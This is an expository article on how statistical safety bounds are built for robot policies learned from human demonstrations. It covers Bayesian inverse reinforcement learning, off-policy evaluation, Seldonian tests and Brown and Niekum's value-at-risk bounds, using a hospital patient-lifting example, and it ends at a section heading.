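# What a statistical safety guarantee means when it rests on a learned model of human intent

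## Rewards, policies and inference from human behaviour

A statistical safety guarantee sets a limit on how badly a system may do and gives a probability that the system stays within it. Engineers can derive the limit from repeated trials when they can measure the outcome that matters, such as how often a brake fails. Many tasks that people would like to give to robots and other AI systems have no such measure. Nobody has written down, as a number, how good a lift out of bed or an answer to a question is, so designers estimate that number, called the reward, from what people do or from which of two results they prefer. This is known as reward learning, or as inverse reinforcement learning when the evidence consists of a person performing the task. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods also return a guarantee, for instance that with 95 per cent probability the system does nearly as well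 as the people who taught it would want, although no one has observed the reward that the guarantee is about.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching an expert. They write that before the robot starts work, one would want a high-confidence bound on how far its way of lifting falls short of the best way by the expert's standards. If the bound is too high, the robot can request more demonstrations until the bound falls within an allowed margin.

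The case was hypothetical in 2017 and is less so now. *Into My Arms* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot, AIREC, moved a 15 kg medical mannequin from a hospital bed to a wheelchair with no caregiver in the loop, although replaying the same motion sometimes failed. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026), care providers taught a robot assistive tasks over several visits to a home, without live feedback from a robotics expert. Suppose a robot taught by nurses comes with a 95 per cent bound on its policy loss. To interpret that bound, a hospital has to know what the loss measures and where the 95 per cent comes from.

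### States, policies and policy loss

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in a state *s*, which might record the position of its arms and the patient's posture, and it takes an action *a*, perhaps a small movement of one joint. State and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, possibly at random. A reward function, R, gives every state a score. The return of one lift is the sum of the scores along the way, with later steps counting for less: the score at step t carries a weight of γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value V^π(R) is the average return of policy π under R, and V*(R) is the value of the best policy for R. Policy loss is the difference:

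V*(R) − V^π(R)

The loss compares a policy with the best policy under R, not with the demonstrator's, so it is never negative and is zero only when the policy cannot be improved. A robot that perfectly copies a clumsy nurse still has a loss. Value is an average over many lifts, so a policy with a small loss may still occasionally drop a patient, if drops are rare enough to barely change the average. The 95 per cent in a bound on policy loss is a probability over possible reward functions, because the robot does not have the nurse's, and not the share of lifts that go well.

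### Rewards built from features

Why not write the reward function by hand? Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer with the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and a mild liking for the middle lane, and the two researchers, competent drivers themselves, did not believe they could state the right weights. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

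R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of measured quantities, the feature space, and w is a list of weights, one for each quantity. The designer fixes φ in advance, so learning the reward means learning w. Because the weights stay the same from step to step, they come out of the sum that defines a policy's value:

V^π(R) = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the expected feature counts: how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, after discounting.

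Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward has two features. The first equals 1 whenever the patient's back has support, and the second equals 1 whenever the grip presses too hard. Their weights are 0.3 and −0.7. A policy that supports the back at every step has a count of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on the first feature. If it also grips too hard at steps 2 and 3, its count on the second is 0.81 + 0.729, or about 1.54. Its value is then 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1.54 ≈ 3 − 1.08 = 1.92. If the best policy gives the same support without the hard grip, the policy loss is 1.08.

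Linearity also saves a great deal of computing. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that once μ(π) has been calculated for a policy, the policy can be scored under thousands of possible reward functions by changing only the weights.

The figure of 1.08 has no natural unit, because multiplying every weight by ten makes the loss ten times larger without changing the best policy. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random. A loss of 0 per cent then means the policy is as good as the best one, and 100 per cent means it is no better than acting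 at random, so a nurse or a hospital manager could set a threshold on it.

Feature spaces vary widely in size. The reward in Brown and Niekum's driving simulator has six yes-or-no features, one for each of five lanes the car could be in and one for whether it is in collision. Brown and colleagues used 64 features that a neural network had learned from recordings of Atari games. For language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a reward that is a linear score on the model's internal representation of a prompt and its answer, which for LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards because each feature may be any function of the state, but no choice of weights can make the reward depend on something that the feature list φ leaves out.

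### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

Watching a nurse at work yields states and actions, and no rewards. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to treat the actions as evidence and to update a probability distribution over reward functions by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

D stands for the observed behaviour. The prior, P(R), expresses how plausible each reward function is before D is observed. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that a person with reward function R would produce D. Their product, rescaled so that it totals 1 over all reward functions, is the reward posterior.

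*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping the whole distribution over reward functions instead of a single best estimate. Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations, and in practice there are few demonstrations. A single estimate shows neither source of uncertainty, and by itself it doesn't provide a probability to attach to a safety bound.

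The designer chooses the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, one peaked at zero when most states matter little, and one with two peaks for tasks with a few valuable goals among many neutral states. Brown and Niekum used the uniform prior and left the effect of alternatives to later work.

The likelihood needs more, namely a human-choice model, an assumed link from what a person wants to what the person does. If nurses never erred, a single action that was not the best under R would rule R out. The usual assumption is softer. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its worth:

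P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions *b*. The constant β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally probable, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Brown and Niekum, who call the constant c, note that earlier studies with expert demonstrations used values from 25 to 500.

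The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its separate actions. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert tries to maximise total reward, and so does not experiment, and that the expert's policy does not change over time. A nurse who tries out a new grip, or who tires towards the end of a shift, breaks one of these assumptions. Nearly two decades later, Bajgar and colleagues still use this formula and call it the standard model.

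Often it is easier to ask people which of two results they prefer. With two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two options' scores affects the predicted preference. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the model to pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, scoring each clip by the sum of its rewards. They compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better, and under the formula alone such mistakes would almost never happen. Liu and colleagues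 describe Bradley-Terry as widely used for learning rewards when training language models.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that demonstrations and comparisons can both be modelled as a person choosing, more or less rationally, from a set of options. The person is shown the options in a comparison, but in a demonstration the options are all the paths the person could have taken, and the designer has to guess what those were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

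None of this is a theory of the mind. The Bradley-Terry model, for example, is useful because its likelihood can be computed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that using the model does not imply that human values are "literally scalar or logistic".

### One choice, two candidate rewards

In the ward example, a nurse can lift a patient slowly or quickly. We treat each lift as a single action with two features, gentleness and speed, and assume there are only two candidate reward functions. The first puts a weight of 0.8 on gentleness and 0.2 on speed (both numbers are invented), and the second reverses the weights.

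| Lift | Gentleness | Speed | Score if gentleness matters most | Score if speed matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Quick | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Suppose the two rewards start at even odds, β is 5, and the nurse lifts slowly. Under the gentle reward, the slow lift scores 0.30 higher than the alternative, so its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82. Under the speedy reward, it scores 0.30 lower, so its probability is 0.18. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior probability of the gentle reward is 0.82/(0.82 + 0.18), or 82 per cent. A second slow lift raises it to 95 per cent.

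Suppose the robot adopts the policy of always lifting slowly. Its policy loss is zero if the gentle reward is the true one and 0.30 if the speedy one is. After watching two lifts, the robot calculates a 95 per cent probability that its loss is zero. Methods for realistic tasks use thousands of sampled reward functions instead of two, and calculate the bound from the resulting distribution of losses.

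### What the 95 per cent takes for granted

Two lifts are very little evidence for 95 per cent confidence, and most of that confidence comes from the choice of β and the starting probability. If β is lowered from 5 to 1, which means trusting the nurse's choices less, the same two lifts give 65 per cent, and it would take ten slow lifts in a row to get back to 95. If β stays at 5 but the gentle reward starts with a 20 per cent chance, the result is 83 per cent. The robot cannot determine from the two lifts which of these settings to use.

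The feature list can also leave out something important. Suppose the patient has an injured shoulder. The nurse supports it in every lift, slow or quick, but the robot leaves it unsupported. Neither candidate reward includes shoulder support, so the calculation still returns 95 per cent, and would do so even after a thousand lifts.

A bound of this kind therefore rests on three ingredients: the prior, which together with the data fixes the posterior; the human-choice model, including its β; and the feature space. Trinh and colleagues write the condition under which a robot may stop asking for demonstrations as

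P(loss ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

where ε is the tolerated loss and α the required probability, say 0.95. Only the demonstrations D stand to the right of the bar. Written out in full, the condition is

P(loss ≤ ε | D, prior, human-choice model, feature space) ≥ α

The calculation shows that the loss is below ε with probability 95 per cent if the ingredients of the calculation are right. A hospital wants a probability without that condition, so somebody has to judge how likely the ingredients are to be right. If the hospital's engineers put that at 80 per cent after seeing the demonstrations, and can say nothing about the loss in the remaining cases, they can conclude only that the loss is below ε with probability at least 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent.

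Even 80 per cent is too high if "right" means exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, observe that the common choice models are very simple and plainly miss much of human behaviour, and they hold that no realistic model will ever be completely free of misspecification. On that view, the condition after "if" in the longer sentence is never strictly met, and the bound's usefulness depends on how much the loss can grow when the ingredients are somewhat wrong.

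## Statistical guarantees when outcomes are observed

A robot needs a prior over rewards and a model of human choice only because nobody has recorded how good its results were. Suppose the ward has sensors in the sling and the chair that score every lift between 0 and 1, and the hospital accepts that score as what it cares about. The robot then doesn't need to infer human intent. The remaining uncertainty comes from having observed a limited number of lifts, which is a familiar statistical problem.

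### Judging a new policy from old records

If the robot has made 1,000 lifts under a policy, their average score directly estimates that policy's value. A hospital would rather know how a new policy will perform before using it on a patient, but at that point it has only records of lifts made under an older policy. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's data is called off-policy evaluation. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) describes the wider aim as a high-confidence guarantee on a policy's behaviour before deployment.

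Old records are informative because the two policies sometimes take the same actions. They take them at different rates, though, so a plain average of the old scores would describe the old policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, correct for this by multiplying each recorded return by an importance weight:

weight = Π_t π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

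The product has one factor for each step of a recorded sequence, or trajectory. Each factor is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The patient's reactions to a given action are equally likely under both policies, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio, and calculating it requires no model of how patients respond.

Take the slow and quick lifts again, with invented numbers, and treat each lift as a single action:

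| Lift | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Average score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The old policy's lifts are half slow and half quick, so the weighted scores average 0.5 × 1.62 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.85. The new policy would also average 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, so the estimate is right on average even though the new policy has never run.

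### From an average to a lower bound

An average over a limited number of lifts may be too high by luck. Concentration inequalities limit how far. The simplest one that Thomas and colleagues consider, usually called Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n independent numbers between 0 and b that share the same true mean μ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ (sample mean) − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 lifts with the policy being evaluated, so no weights are needed and b is 1. The scores average 0.8. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, so the term after the minus sign is 0.039 and the lower bound is 0.761. This is a confidence bound, which means that if the hospital repeatedly collected 1,000 fresh lifts and recomputed the bound each time, at least 95 per cent of the bounds would lie below the true mean.

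If the 1,000 returns instead come from an old policy and can be as large as 10 after weighting, the subtracted term is ten times larger. With the same average of 0.8, the bound drops from 0.761 to 0.413. Raising it back to 0.761 would take 100,000 lifts.

The maximum can be much larger than ten. In the table above, one slow lift has a weight of 1.8, so a task with 20 such choices in a row could produce a weight of 1.8^20, or about 127,000. Thomas and colleagues had this problem in mountain car, a standard test task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A weighted return could reach about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion, although the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity they knew was between 0 and 1.

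They solved this by capping every weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true mean, and the bound no longer depends on the huge theoretical maximum. They chose the threshold using one twentieth of the data and computed the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold chosen independently of the data it caps. On the mountain car problem, the new bound was 0.154, close to the sample mean of 0.191.

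Even so, the method needs a lot of data. Thomas and colleagues also tested it on a simulator of web advertising, fitted to records from a large company's site, where a new policy raised the click rate from about 0.38 to 0.43 per cent. They needed 2 million trajectories to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new policy was any better. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day collects that many in about a week, but a ward that makes fifty lifts a day would need more than a century.

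All these bounds concern the average return, and a high average doesn't rule out a rare fall. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) therefore bounds the whole distribution of returns. The method calculates the weighted share of recorded trajectories whose return is at or below a given value, puts a confidence interval around that share, and repeats this for a number of values to form a band. The band gives limits on the mean, the median and the average of the worst 5 per cent of returns, all of which hold simultaneously with the stated probability. As before, the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps.

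### The Seldonian test

A bound on one policy's value does not yet tell a learning algorithm which policy to hand over. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user set a minimum performance and a value of δ, and their algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalised this to any undesirable behaviour that the user can measure. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

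Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, alg(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm produces from D, and g measures undesirable behaviour on a scale where anything above 0 is unacceptable. For the robot, g could be the new policy's average rate of falls minus the present policy's. D is the only random quantity in the formula, so the probability describes how often the algorithm would return an unacceptable solution across the data sets it might have received.

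The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a candidate that it predicts will perform well and pass the test, and the other part only for the test, which computes a high-confidence upper bound on g with a tool such as Hoeffding's inequality. If the bound is at or below 0, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The split matters because a search over many policies favours those that looked good by luck. If an engineer tested 100 unsafe policies at the 5 per cent level on the same data, about five could pass. Testing one candidate once on fresh data keeps the error rate at 5 per cent.

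An algorithm that never returned a solution would satisfy the formula, so it also matters how often a Seldonian algorithm finds a useful one. The 2019 paper includes an experiment on insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, in which g measured any increase in low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

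Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that the average of a finite number of results is exactly normally distributed. Their insulin algorithm is quasi-Seldonian. They also state that the framework does not give machines human-like values or prevent harms that the user never considered. The user does not have to know in advance which policies cause harm, but the algorithm needs data that record the harm when it occurs, such as blood sugar readings.

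### When the premises fail

The guarantees above hold under conditions on how the data arose. When a condition fails, the lower bound may be cautious, meaning lower than it needs to be, or false more often than the stated 5 per cent. A cautious bound is much less serious for a hospital than a false one, because it only delays a good policy.

Calculating the importance weight requires the old policy's probabilities, which are in its denominator. If a computer chose the old actions, it can log the probability of each one, but nurses can't do this for their own choices. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) gives the similar example of medical records in which nobody knows how the doctors chose treatments. An analyst can estimate the probabilities from the records, but Chandak and colleagues point out that their bounds then lose guaranteed coverage. Errors in these estimates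 can make the weighted average too high or too low. In the table above, the true probability of a slow lift under the old policy is 0.5. If the analyst estimates it as 0.45, the weighted average comes to 0.94 instead of the true 0.85, and with enough data the lower bound will end up above the true value. An estimate of 0.55 gives 0.78, a cautious underestimate.

The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one takes, a condition called overlap. Trajectories that include an action the old policy could never take are missing from the records, and the weighted average in effect counts them as zero. Thomas and colleagues prove that when returns cannot be negative, this only makes the lower bound more cautious, since zero is then the worst score a trajectory could have had. But if a fall counts as −1 and a safe lift as 0, a missing trajectory counts as a safe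 one, and the bound may be too high. Adding 1 to every score makes the bound cautious again. Hanna and colleagues rescaled returns to lie between 0 and 1 in all their experiments, after early runs without rescaling gave overconfident bounds.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent trajectories. Suppose the 1,000 lifts involve only 20 patients with 50 lifts each, and all lifts of the same patient get the same score. There are then only 20 independent scores, so the correct bound is 0.526. Using n = 1,000 gives 0.761, which is far too high. Some later methods treat single steps as independent, or assume that a long record settles into a stable pattern. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) argues that these conditions generally don't hold in practice, because there are usually few trajectories and the steps within each depend on one another.

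These guarantees also require the future to resemble the past. Wang and colleagues give the example of medicines that researchers first test on young, healthy people and doctors later give to the elderly. A bound from the robot's trial period may be false if the ward's patients later become heavier, and is conservative if they become lighter. Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender system with five items whose appeal to users changed over 1,000 episodes. Bounds that did not account for the change failed to contain the true distribution of returns, by a wide margin when the change was fast.

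A bound can still hold after the setting changes if we assume a limit on the change. Chandak and colleagues show that if the share of returns below any given score differs by at most ε between the old and new settings, widening the band by ε restores the guarantee. For the 1,000 lifts, an ε of 0.05 would lower the bound from 0.761 to 0.711. Data from the old setting cannot show whether 0.05 is large enough.

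Finally, hidden confounding occurs when whoever chose the old actions knew something that affects the outcome but was not recorded. Suppose half the patients are frail, which the nurses can see but do not record. Nurses lift 90 per cent of sturdy patients quickly and only 10 per cent of frail ones. A quick lift scores 0.9 for a sturdy patient and 0.3 for a frail one, so a robot that lifts everybody quickly would average 0.6. But nine out of ten quick lifts in the records involve sturdy patients, so the recorded quick lifts average 0.84. Collecting more records would not correct this, and the lower bound calculated from them is false because it is too high. If the nurses had instead reserved quick lifts for the frail, the bound would have been cautious.

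Chandak and colleagues prove that logged probabilities remove this problem. A quick lift logged with a probability of 0.1 at the moment of choice would get a weight of 10, while one logged with a probability of 0.9 would get a weight of 1.1. The weighted average would then be 0.6, the correct value, even though the data don't include frailty. Without logged probabilities, the analyst has to assume something about the hidden factor, such as a limit on its strength, as in sensitivity analysis.

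### Bootstrap, model-based and value intervals

Because exact bounds need so much data, many researchers settle for approximate ones. The bootstrap draws a new data set of the same size from the recorded one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the estimate. After many rounds, for example 2,000, the lower bound is the value that 5 per cent of the estimates fall below. Hanna and colleagues combine this with a model of the environment learned from the records, in which they simulate the new policy. They call these bounds "semi-safe" because the error rate is only approximately 5 per cent and can exceed it. In their two test tasks, the error rate was about 5 per cent or lower, except with as few as two trajectories.

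If the true environment lies outside the family of models that the designer allows, the learned model's estimate settles on a wrong value, however much data is collected. Hanna and colleagues deliberately fitted a model of the wrong form in one of their tasks, a simulated walk between cliffs. The resulting lower bound was too low, which made it loose but not unsafe. They warn that the method would be unsafe if the error made the bound too high.

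*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) measured coverage by drawing 200 data sets from a small grid task with a known answer, computing an interval from each, and counting how many intervals contained the answer. Bootstrap intervals came close to their nominal coverage with plenty of data, but they usually fell short of it, and fell far short with fewer than 50 episodes. Adding artificial noise to the rewards largely corrected this but often made the intervals wider than necessary. Most of the older methods in the comparison, including those based on Hoeffding's inequality and on Student's t-test, had coverage far above or far below the nominal level.

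Other methods don't need the old policy's probabilities. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) estimates from the data how much more often the new policy would visit each state and action. Its intervals had more accurate coverage than the alternatives in several simulated tasks, but coverage was worse in a test that used neural networks to control a robot arm. That test measured how often the intervals contained the median estimate from a large group of networks trained on the same kind of data, not the policy's actual value.

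Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, build an interval from two guesses. One, q, is a guess at the expected return from each state and action under the new policy π. The other, w, is a guess at how much more often π visits each state and action than the data do. They combine the two into

L(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + E[ w(s, a) ( r + γ q(s′, π) − q(s, a) ) ]

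where s₀ is the starting state, r the recorded reward, s′ the next state, and q(s, π) the return that q predicts when π chooses the action. If q is exactly right, the inner bracket averages zero and L equals the policy's value whatever w is. If w is exactly right, L equals the policy's value whatever q is. An analyst can therefore fix any w and let q range over a set of candidates, and as long as the true q is among them, the policy's value lies between the smallest and the largest L. The same works with the roles reversed, so the final interval is valid if either set of candidates contains the truth.

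Jiang and Huang's theory leaves out sampling error. With small samples in a pole-balancing task, their interval often missed the true value until they added a bootstrap. A larger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that their method still needs "unverifiable assumptions", namely that one of the two sets contains the true function. They advise against using such intervals as they are in applications.

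### From recorded scores to inferred ones

All of these methods start from recorded rewards. Without sensors, the hospital could instead score 1,000 new lifts between 0 and 1, using a reward function learned from nurses' demonstrations. If the scores average 0.8, Hoeffding's inequality again gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.761, because it requires only independent numbers in a known range. But this is now a bound on the mean learned score, not the mean recorded reward. The Seldonian test also works on learned scores, and engineers have run it on language models with a learned measure of harm as g.

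Suppose the learned reward ignores shoulder support and so overrates the lifts by 0.1 on average. Their true mean score is then about 0.7, below the supposed lower bound. Scoring 100,000 lifts instead of 1,000 would raise the bound to 0.796, further from the true mean. More data average out errors that vary independently from lift to lift, but they don't remove an error in the learned reward, which all the scores share. To get a lower bound on how well the lifts match what the nurses want, the hospital would have to subtract the average gap between the learned and true scores, but the lifts contain no information about the size of that gap.

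## Bounds computed from a posterior over rewards

The nurses' behaviour carries some information about what they want, while the robot's own lifts carry none. Researchers have used such behaviour in two ways to bound how badly a robot may perform. Older bounds cover every possible set of reward weights at once, while newer ones focus on the reward functions that are plausible under the posterior and need far fewer demonstrations.

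### Bounds from feature counts

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a robot can do nearly as well as an expert without ever learning the weights. Abbeel and Ng showed this in 2004 for their algorithm, which may never recover the expert's reward function but performs close to the expert when judged by it. In terms of the expected feature counts μ, the robot falls short of the expert by

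w·(μ(expert) − μ(robot))

If the two lists of counts nearly agree, this is small whatever the weights w are.

Suppose the nurses accumulate 9.5 of back support and 0.3 of hard grip, while the robot accumulates 9.0 and 1.5. The counts differ by 0.5 and 1.2. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the worst case for the robot puts all the weight on hard grip, and the shortfall is 1.2. Brown and Niekum use this largest difference as a baseline for their method. The difference bounds the policy loss only if the nurses act optimally, since otherwise the best policy may be much better than theirs.

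In practice the robot has to estimate the expert's counts from demonstrations, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. As Brown and Niekum state Abbeel and Ng's result, the robot comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. Halving ε quadruples the number of demonstrations. A γ close to 1 also raises it, because the counts then add up over more steps and vary over a wider range.

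*A game-theoretic approach to apprenticeship learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2008) gave a different algorithm, whose policy may be substantially better than the expert's. Its bound replaces the 2k at the front of the formula with 18, so it requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features. Trinh and colleagues calculated how many demonstrations both bounds require in small grid worlds. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 per cent on their normalised scale, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3.7 million. Even guaranteeing a loss of at most 50 per cent, which is halfway to acting at random, requires 65,000 and 146,000 demonstrations respectively.

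These bounds require neither a prior over rewards nor a model of human choice. They are confidence bounds that hold whatever the true weights are, as long as the feature list is correct.

### Sampling rewards and sorting losses

The worst case in the ward example is a reward under which only hard grip matters. A nurse who sometimes grips harder to keep the patient's back supported gives evidence against that reward, and the feature-count bound ignores it. Brown and Niekum's algorithm uses it. An engineer supplies the policy to be judged, the demonstrations, a model of the task without its rewards, a value for β, and two probabilities, α and δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

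1. Draw N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the reward posterior.
2. For each one, compute the policy loss Z_i = V*(R_i) − V^π(R_i).
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the loss in position k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up, and z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645.

The first step takes most of the work. The posterior has no simple formula to sample from, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weights, a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step it proposes slightly different weights, solves the task under them, and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be given those weights. It always accepts the new weights if their posterior probability is higher than that of the current ones, and sometimes accepts them if it is lower. In the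 long run, the walk visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

Solving the task thousands of times is slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) speeds this up by sampling the action values Q* instead of the rewards, because calculating rewards from action values is much faster than calculating action values from rewards.

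The last step estimates the value at risk. With α = 0.95, this is the level that the loss exceeds with probability 5 per cent when the reward function is drawn from the posterior. Given 1,000 sampled losses sorted from smallest to largest, Brown and Niekum's formula selects the 961st, which is at least as large as the true value at risk in about 95 per cent of runs. The natural estimate, the 950th, would be too low in about half of runs, because the number of sampled losses below the true value at risk varies from run to run, with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9.

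### Risk over rewards and simulation error

The probability α accounts for the robot's uncertainty about the nurse's reward function by setting how much of the posterior the bound must cover. The estimate also relies on a limited number of samples, and δ is the chance that this makes it too low.

With 100,000 samples, the formula gives the 95,113th loss, which is 95.1 per cent of the way up the list instead of 96.1. If an engineer stayed at 96.1 per cent, δ would shrink to practically zero. In both cases, the extra computing describes the same posterior more precisely but adds no information about the nurse, and the remaining 5 per cent of the posterior is as large as before.

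In the example of the slow and quick lifts, the posterior after two slow lifts gave a 95.3 per cent probability that always lifting slowly has no loss, and a 4.7 per cent probability that its loss is 0.30. Of 1,000 sampled reward functions, about 953 give a loss of zero, so the 961st smallest loss is usually 0.30. Of 100,000, about 95,260 give zero, so the 95,113th smallest is nearly always zero. Drawing more samples therefore usually lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0, without any new observation of the nurse. A third slow lift would raise the probability of zero loss to 98.9 per cent, and 1,000 samples would then be more than enough to give a bound of zero.

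The formula for k also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring points on a random walk are correlated. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest, which leaves about 495. This weakens the correlation but may not remove it. If 1,000 correlated samples are only as informative as 100 independent ones, the 961st loss reaches the true value at risk in roughly 70 per cent of runs instead of 95. The problem is worse if the walk never reaches some plausible region of weights, because the sorted list of losses then gives no sign that the region is missing.

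### One demonstration instead of 23,146

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, which alone determined the reward. A simulated demonstrator with randomly drawn reward weights moved optimally through each world for 100 steps per demonstration. Brown and Niekum knew the true weights, so they could check each bound against the true loss. The policy they tested came from a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

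| Demonstrations | Bound, α = 0.95 | Bound, α = 0.99 | Syed and Schapire's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.937 | 1.143 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.253 | 0.294 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.133 | 0.154 | 47.53 |

The bound with α = 0.95 was at or above the true loss in 98 per cent of cases, and the other two bounds always were. But no policy in these worlds can lose more than 10, because the rewards of any two terrains differ by at most 1 and the discount weights sum to 10. Syed and Schapire's bound is therefore not useful here until there are about 200 demonstrations. Brown and Niekum calculate that it needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.937, the value the new method gives after one demonstration.

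The difference comes from assumptions, mainly the human-choice model. Brown and Niekum set β to 100, which makes an action whose expected return is 0.1 below the best e^10, or about 22,000, times less probable than the best one. A single observed step therefore almost rules out any reward function under which some other action would have been better by 0.1, and each demonstration contains up to 100 different steps. The feature-count bounds use only the feature totals at the end of a demonstration.

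The prior also helped. It was uniform over the allowed weights, and the experimenters drew the true weights at random from the same set, so the prior described the simulated demonstrators correctly. Finally, the new bound can ignore the worst 5 per cent of the posterior, while the old one must hold for any weights. Since the simulation satisfied these assumptions, the 98 per cent result confirms that the calculation works when they are true. It does not establish that such a bound would also be right 95 per cent of the time for a fixed demonstrator.

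In another test, Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, the bounds fell below the true loss more often as the policy got worse, except at α = 0.99. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held more than 95 per cent of the time even for the worst policies. A hospital is most likely to have a poor policy early in training, when it also has the fewest demonstrations.

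Brown and Niekum also tested a demonstrator that took a random action 20 per cent of the time. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were rarely too low and still tighter than the feature-count baseline. With β = 50, within the range that earlier studies had used for experts, the bounds were tighter still but often understated the true loss, because the calculation treated random actions as deliberate. They left the choice of β for a particular person and task to future work.

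### Ranking policies in a driving simulator

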